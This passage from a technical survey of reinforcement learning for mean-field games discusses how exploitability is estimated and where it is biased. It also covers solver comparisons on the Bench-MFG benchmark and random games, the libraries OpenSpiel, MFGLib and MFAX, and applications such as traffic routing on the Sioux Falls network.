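1. working forwards from μ₀, compute the mean-field flow that arises when everyone follows π;
2. working backwards from the last step, compute the value of each state for an agent that always takes the best action against that flow;
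3. working backwards again, compute the value of each state for an agent that follows π.

The exploitability is the difference between the two values at the first step, averaged over μ₀.

A stationary game has no last step to work backward from, so Magnino and colleagues start with a value of zero for every state and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, the error after T repetitions is at most γᵀ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, about 1,150 repetitions bring the error below 0.001.

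Without a model, researchers have to replace the second pass with a trained best response. The gain from any particular deviation is only a lower bound on exploitability, so if the trained response earns ε less than the best one, the estimate is ε too low.

On the static beach, the exploitability is 37 when everyone stands at the bar. A learner that finds only the position two places away gets −12 instead of −40, which gives an estimate of 28. This underestimate tends to be worst in games where good deviations are hard to find, so a hard game can look better solved than an easy one. If SAC missed a profitable action while learning the policy, another run of SAC used to evaluate it may also miss that action.

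Laurière and colleagues describe approximate exploitability, which takes less computation because it considers only a finite set of deviations, such as the policies from earlier iterations. If every earlier policy also sent people to the bar, the approximate exploitability would be zero instead of 37. The flocking experiments used an estimate of this general kind.

Sampling can produce the opposite error. Suppose ten earlier policies all earn exactly as much as the current one, but each estimated return has a random error of about 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.15 too high on average, because the policy with the highest estimate tends to be the one with the largest positive error.

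Common noise is another source of overestimation. Wibault and colleagues compute the best deviation separately for each sampled sequence of shocks, so the deviating agent in effect knows both the current population and the future shocks. Suppose agents must choose between two places before a coin toss decides which place gives a reward of 1. No agent can expect more than 1/2, but a deviator who knew the result would get 1, so the measured exploitability would be 1/2 even at an exact equilibrium.

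### Exact solvers give different rankings

Laurière and colleagues compared seven algorithms on several grid games, with known rules and no reinforcement learning. In their four-room game, a parameter p sets how often a random nudge moves an agent into a neighbouring cell. With p = 1, fictitious play and mirror descent converged best, while plain fixed-point iteration failed. With p = 0.1, the problem was harder, and fictitious play converged more slowly than mirror descent. Frequent nudges probably make the problem easier because they spread the population out whatever the policy does.

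Combining fictitious play with a softmax response reduced exploitability faster at first, but progress later stalled, probably because of the softmax's bias. Fixed-point iteration with a softmax failed at every temperature tried. A damped version, which moves the mean field a constant fraction of the way towards each new response, did badly when the fraction was too large or too small but worked for values in between.

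Mirror descent was also fastest in the maze game, which lasted 70 steps. But the ranking reversed in a game where two populations start in different rooms and try to swap rooms. Two doors connect the rooms, and each population has a larger group at one door and a smaller group at the other. Agents lose reward for sharing a cell with the other population.

Plain fixed-point iteration solved this game almost immediately. When the penalty for meeting was high, the smaller group in each room took the longer route through the other door to avoid the oncoming crowd. Mirror descent converged extremely slowly or not at all, and its agents drifted around their own rooms instead of crossing.

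The rules of this game may explain this result. Movement has no random noise, and once each population has settled on a door, the best route is probably strictly better than the alternatives, which suits fixed-point iteration. Mirror descent used the same learning rate, 0.05, as in the longer games, but an episode here lasts only 11 steps, so rewards have less time to add up and each update may have changed the policy too little. The survey does not report tests of other learning rates on this game.

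### Adding reinforcement learning

The same survey shows how much accuracy a learned best response can cost. People move for ten steps on a ring of ten positions, like to be near the centre, and dislike crowds. Laurière and colleagues ran fictitious play with three ways of finding the best response:

- backward induction, which is exact;
- tabular Q-learning, with 50 training episodes in each iteration;
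- a DQN combined with the average-policy network of D-AFP, with either 50 or 200 episodes.

Over ten runs, tabular Q-learning did about as well as the exact method. The neural networks did worse, although increasing the episodes from 50 to 200 lowered exploitability and made the runs more consistent. The researchers had not searched for good network settings, so a DQN could do better than this. They also point out that deep learning is mainly useful for much larger problems. Here the table needs only 300 entries, one for each combination of position, time step and action.

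The larger tests of D-AFP and D-MOMD, described earlier, still used grids small enough to compute the mean field exactly. In the simulations in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), exact dynamic programming generally matched or beat methods that learn from samples when it was possible to use it. Tests on such small problems can therefore reveal deep learning's errors, but not the advantage that would justify using it.

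### The classes of games in Bench-MFG

Magnino and colleagues introduced *Bench-MFG* because researchers had mostly tested their algorithms on separate, often simple examples. It sorts stationary games by their mathematical structure:

| Class | Property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | The crowd affects nothing | Walking towards higher-numbered positions |
| Contractive | Each round of fixed-point iteration brings any two populations closer | Two states with a high cost of switching |
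| Monotone | Crowded places become less rewarding | Beach bar |
| Potential | All crowd effects come from one function | Four rooms |
| Cyclic | Crowd effects go round in a circle | Rock-paper-scissors |
| Dynamics-coupled | The crowd changes the transitions | Epidemic, and a grid where crowds block movement |

The classes overlap. The beach bar, for example, also has a potential.

Games in which agents don't interact serve as a basic check. In one, agents occupy a line of seven positions, and an agent's reward is its position number, minus 0.1 if it moves. Because the reward doesn't depend on the other agents, any policy that is optimal for a single agent is also an equilibrium.

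The benchmark compares eight algorithms: plain and damped fixed-point iteration, fictitious play, three kinds of policy iteration, mirror descent, and the particle swarm method. All start from the same random policy in each game. The published curves show results for the settings with the lowest average final exploitability over four runs. This favours methods with more settings to tune. Plain fixed-point iteration and fictitious play have none, while mirror descent has a learning rate and a temperature.

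On the hand-made games, mirror descent often reached low exploitability, particularly in rock-paper-scissors, but it was very sensitive to its settings. Fictitious play converged even in games that are not monotone, where it has no convergence guarantee. The swarm method beat fictitious play on several of these games.

In the grid where crowds block movement, everybody standing still can be an equilibrium. Agents lose 1 for every step spent away from the target corner and 0.1 for trying to move. Once the target holds 18% of the population, nobody else can get in, so moving only adds to an agent's losses. Any distribution with at least 18% at the target is therefore an equilibrium if everyone rests. Exploitability is then zero, even though up to 82% of the population may be stuck outside.

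### Random games

Hand-made games may happen to suit a particular algorithm, so Magnino and colleagues also generate games at random. They start with random rewards and transitions that don't depend on the crowd, then add random crowd effects in one of two ways.

Suppose an action leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and never to state 3, and the current crowd has effects of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3 on the three states. With an additive effect, the weights become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, which normalize to probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, so the crowd has made state 3 reachable. With a multiplicative effect, the weights become 0.5 × 1.1, 0.5 × 0.8 and 0 × 1.3, which normalize to about 58%, 42% and 0%. In this case, the crowd can change how likely the possible transitions are but cannot make new ones possible. The crowd affects rewards in the same two ways.

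The next table gives the mean and standard deviation of final exploitability over ten games of each type. The column headings give the effect of the crowd on transitions first and on rewards second:

| Algorithm | 5 states, additive / multiplicative | 5 states, multiplicative / multiplicative | 25 states, additive / additive | 25 states, multiplicative / additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point iteration | 1.65 ± 3.30 | 0.07 ± 0.22 | 0.00095 ± 0.0017 | 0.00021 ± 0.0006 |
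| Damped fixed-point iteration | 1.45 ± 2.85 | 0.04 ± 0.12 | 0.00085 ± 0.0017 | 0.00003 ± 0.0001 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 ± 1.65 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.0026 ± 0.0036 | 0.00033 ± 0.0007 |
| Policy iteration | 1.87 ± 3.59 | 0.04 ± 0.12 | 0.0030 ± 0.0046 | 0.0027 ± 0.0080 |
| Smoothed policy iteration | 2.32 ± 4.87 | 0.32 ± 0.97 | 0.00098 ± 0.0026 | 0.00029 ± 0.0009 |
| Boltzmann policy iteration | 1.06 ± 1.86 | 0.74 ± 0.85 | 0.95 ± 0.29 | 0.93 ± 0.32 |
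| Mirror descent | 2.31 ± 3.08 | 1.01 ± 0.43 | 1.44 ± 0.39 | 1.47 ± 0.45 |
| Particle swarm | 0.23 ± 0.21 | 0.18 ± 0.24 | 3.86 ± 1.90 | 4.02 ± 2.16 |

Mirror descent did better than plain fixed-point iteration on hand-made games, but on the games with 25 states and additive effects it ended with about 1,500 times the exploitability of fixed-point iteration.

The two methods also fail in different ways, as their standard deviations show. In the second column, fixed-point iteration has a mean of 0.073 and a standard deviation of 0.219, exactly three times as large. Ten non-negative results have this ratio when one game has an exploitability of about 0.73 and the other nine are practically zero, so fixed-point iteration solved nine games and failed on one. Mirror descent's mean of 1.01 and standard deviation of 0.43 imply moderate errors in most of the ten games.

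Perolat and colleagues, by contrast, found that mirror descent did well on random games, but they used a different kind of random game. In their games, the crowd affects agents only through a penalty proportional to log μ(x). Laurière and colleagues note that this penalty makes the games monotone, with a unique equilibrium. In *Bench-MFG*, random crowd effects may attract or repel agents and also change the transitions, so the convergence proof for mirror descent does not apply. Mirror descent's need for careful tuning may have added to its errors.

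### Larger random games are not necessarily harder

Magnino and colleagues also increased the number of states from 10 to 400. With multiplicative effects on transitions and additive effects on rewards, fixed-point iteration, fictitious play and most forms of policy iteration had an average exploitability below 0.001. When the two types of effect were swapped, average exploitability stayed below 0.02 at 400 states, far lower than the 1.65 that fixed-point iteration averaged on the five-state games with the same structure.

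How the games are built may explain why larger ones are not harder. The crowd's effect on a transition is an average of independent random numbers, one for each state, weighted by the share of the population in that state. If the population is evenly spread, the typical size of this average is 1/√|X|, or 0.45 with 5 states, 0.2 with 25 and 0.05 with 400. The crowd therefore matters less in the larger games, which makes them closer to ordinary single-agent problems. Good results at 400 states show that the algorithms can handle a larger table, but they are weaker evidence that the algorithms can handle large games with strong crowd effects.

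The swarm method did not scale. At 400 states, its average exploitability was about 5.3, and it took about 432 seconds, compared with 274 for fictitious play and 173 to 181 for the others. A policy for 400 states and six actions consists of 2,400 numbers, and a swarm of 200 candidates covers very little of the space of possible policies. Adding candidates reduces exploitability only slowly. In the four-rooms problem, increasing the swarm from 50 to 800 candidates reduced exploitability from 0.99 to 0.64, while the running time on an ordinary processor rose from 6 to 67 seconds.

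Nearly all of these figures come from solvers that use the game's rules to compute each best response or policy value exactly. The comparison of PPO and DQN covers only the beach bar game and still uses the model to calculate exploitability. The suite leaves out finite-horizon games and continuous states. It therefore tests the outer loops of the algorithms more thoroughly than the deep learning inside them. Researchers can insert a learned best response through a standard interface, so the same games could support a broader comparison.

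### Software libraries

Three open-source libraries let researchers run such experiments without writing every game and algorithm from scratch. OpenSpiel, hosted by DeepMind, is a general library for learning in games that includes a module for mean-field games. MFGLib and MFAX cover only mean-field games.

| | OpenSpiel | MFGLib | MFAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical algorithms | Fixed-point iteration, fictitious play, mirror descent, Boltzmann policy iteration | Fictitious play, mirror descent, prior descent, MF-OMO | None |
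| Deep learning algorithms | D-AFP, D-MOMD | None | SPG, RSPG, M-OMD, PPO with and without memory |
| Population update | Exact | Exact | Exact or by simulating agents |
| Common noise | No | No | Yes |
| Agents with partial information | No | No | Yes |
| Several starting distributions | No | No | Yes |
| Time per population update | 5.4 ms | 358 ms | 0.30 ms exact, 0.44 ms simulated |

The last four rows come from a comparison by Wibault and colleagues, who developed MFAX. They measured the times on a linear-quadratic game with 100 positions and seven actions, excluding compilation time. At these speeds, 6,000 updates would take about 2 seconds with MFAX, 33 seconds with OpenSpiel and 36 minutes with MFGLib.

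MFAX is fast partly because it avoids the full table of transition probabilities between states. For 100 positions, that table has 10,000 entries, most of them zero because an agent can move only a few places per step. MFAX instead calculates where the agents in each state go and adds up the arrivals. It needs to store only the population and the policy, which together take 800 numbers in this game. It also processes states and actions in parallel on a graphics processor. The speedup may differ in other games, and a faster population update helps less when an algorithm spends most of its time training a network.

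OpenSpiel was originally designed for games with a finite number of players, and this still affects how it represents a mean-field game. Laurière and colleagues explain that it treats the representative agent, the population and chance as three players who take turns. OpenSpiel focuses mainly on finite-horizon games and includes most of the games in the first table, as well as random games and traffic routing.

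Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *MFGLib*, criticise OpenSpiel's mean-field module as experimental and hard to customise. The user gives their library the number of time steps, the sizes of the state and action spaces, the starting distribution, and two functions that give the rewards and transitions for any population. The library solves the game and reports exploitability and running time. Its MF-OMO algorithm treats the search for an equilibrium as a single optimisation problem instead of alternating between policies and mean fields.

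MFGLib can also search automatically for good settings, on one game or across several. This helps with methods such as mirror descent, whose results depend heavily on step size. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) published the library in the *Journal of Open Source Software* in April, and *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* uses it to study the epidemic game with Cui and Koeppl's parameters.

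Rawat points out that shared code matters because small choices in reinforcement learning can decide whether an algorithm converges. Rawat also argues that common benchmarks help researchers compare results and find failures, even though the problems are stylised versions of real ones.

### Traffic routing

The most detailed application in this literature is traffic. In *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion*, Cabannes, Laurière and colleagues (2021) model drivers who choose a route through a road network. A driver's state is the current road and the time left before reaching its end. Travel times depend on the number of vehicles on each road, so the crowd affects each driver through the state transitions.

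In an extended abstract, the same team (Bayen, Goubault and colleagues, 2022) explains that navigation apps have changed traffic patterns and made new kinds of control possible, such as dynamic road pricing. The model can reproduce different departure times and queues that spill back from one road onto another. Computing a Nash equilibrium for N individual drivers is PPAD-complete, so the team turned to the mean-field version.

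The first tests used two classic small networks. The Pigou network has two parallel roads. One slows down as more people use it, and the other always takes the same time. The Braess network shows how an extra road can make everyone slower. In the textbook version, drivers need 1.5 time units without a shortcut and 2 with it, because each driver gains by taking the shortcut but together they overload the roads leading to and from it. The researchers adapted the Braess network so that traffic moves over time.

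The baseline was sampled counterfactual regret minimisation, a method developed for games such as poker. It records how much better each alternative action would have done, called its regret, and shifts probability towards the actions with the most regret. Computing the mean-field equilibrium with mirror descent was easier than computing the N-player equilibrium with this baseline. On both small networks, the mean-field policy was an excellent approximation to the N-player equilibrium with more than about 30 drivers. The worst-case bounds discussed earlier can require millions of agents, so they can be far too pessimistic for a particular game.

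The larger test used the road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, a standard example in traffic research. Mirror descent computed a mean-field equilibrium for 14,000 vehicles travelling between two pairs of origins and destinations. The congestion function came from an open dataset, which makes the roads more realistic than an artificial grid. But real traffic has many more origins and destinations, and the test was a simulation with a known model that did not use deep reinforcement learning.

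A later routing example suggests that the result can depend on where the algorithm starts. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* adapts the OpenSpiel version of this game and reports three equilibria. When runs started close to one of them, 65% to 75% ended there, compared with 25% to 45% when the starting points were most widely scattered. A traffic planner who ran the algorithm once could therefore wrongly conclude that only one traffic pattern is possible.

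### Dispatch, networks, energy and markets

Evidence from other applications is more limited. In ride-hailing, Cui and Koeppl's taxi game uses an artificial map, and their deep learning method did not converge in this game. Li and colleagues' dispatch method outperformed centralised ones in fleet performance, but this does not show that the drivers' policies form an equilibrium.

For computer networks, Laurière and colleagues cite a study by Mao and colleagues (2022) that applied an actor-critic method with neural networks to cloud resource management. Laurière and colleagues also list many mean-field models of communication and energy systems, including interference in dense 5G networks and the coordination of electricity demand. Most of these models predate the deep learning methods described here, and they do not show that a method such as DQN can find their equilibria.

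Among market applications, advertising comes closest to practical use. Guo and colleagues, one of whom was affiliated with Amazon, state in a footnote that Amazon Advertising used an early version of MFGLib internally for research and production, reportedly with good results. The footnote does not describe the task, the number of advertisers or a baseline, so the size of any improvement is unknown. MFGLib's solvers also work from a known model, so this is not evidence that deep reinforcement learning has been deployed.

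The macroeconomic experiments of Yang and colleagues and of Wibault and colleagues used standard economic models rather than a live market, so the learned policies can be no more realistic than the simulated households and prices. Rawat identifies this reliance on accurate simulators as a general limit on reinforcement learning in economics. In their 2024 survey, Laurière and colleagues still hoped that learning methods for mean-field games would find concrete applications in the near future.
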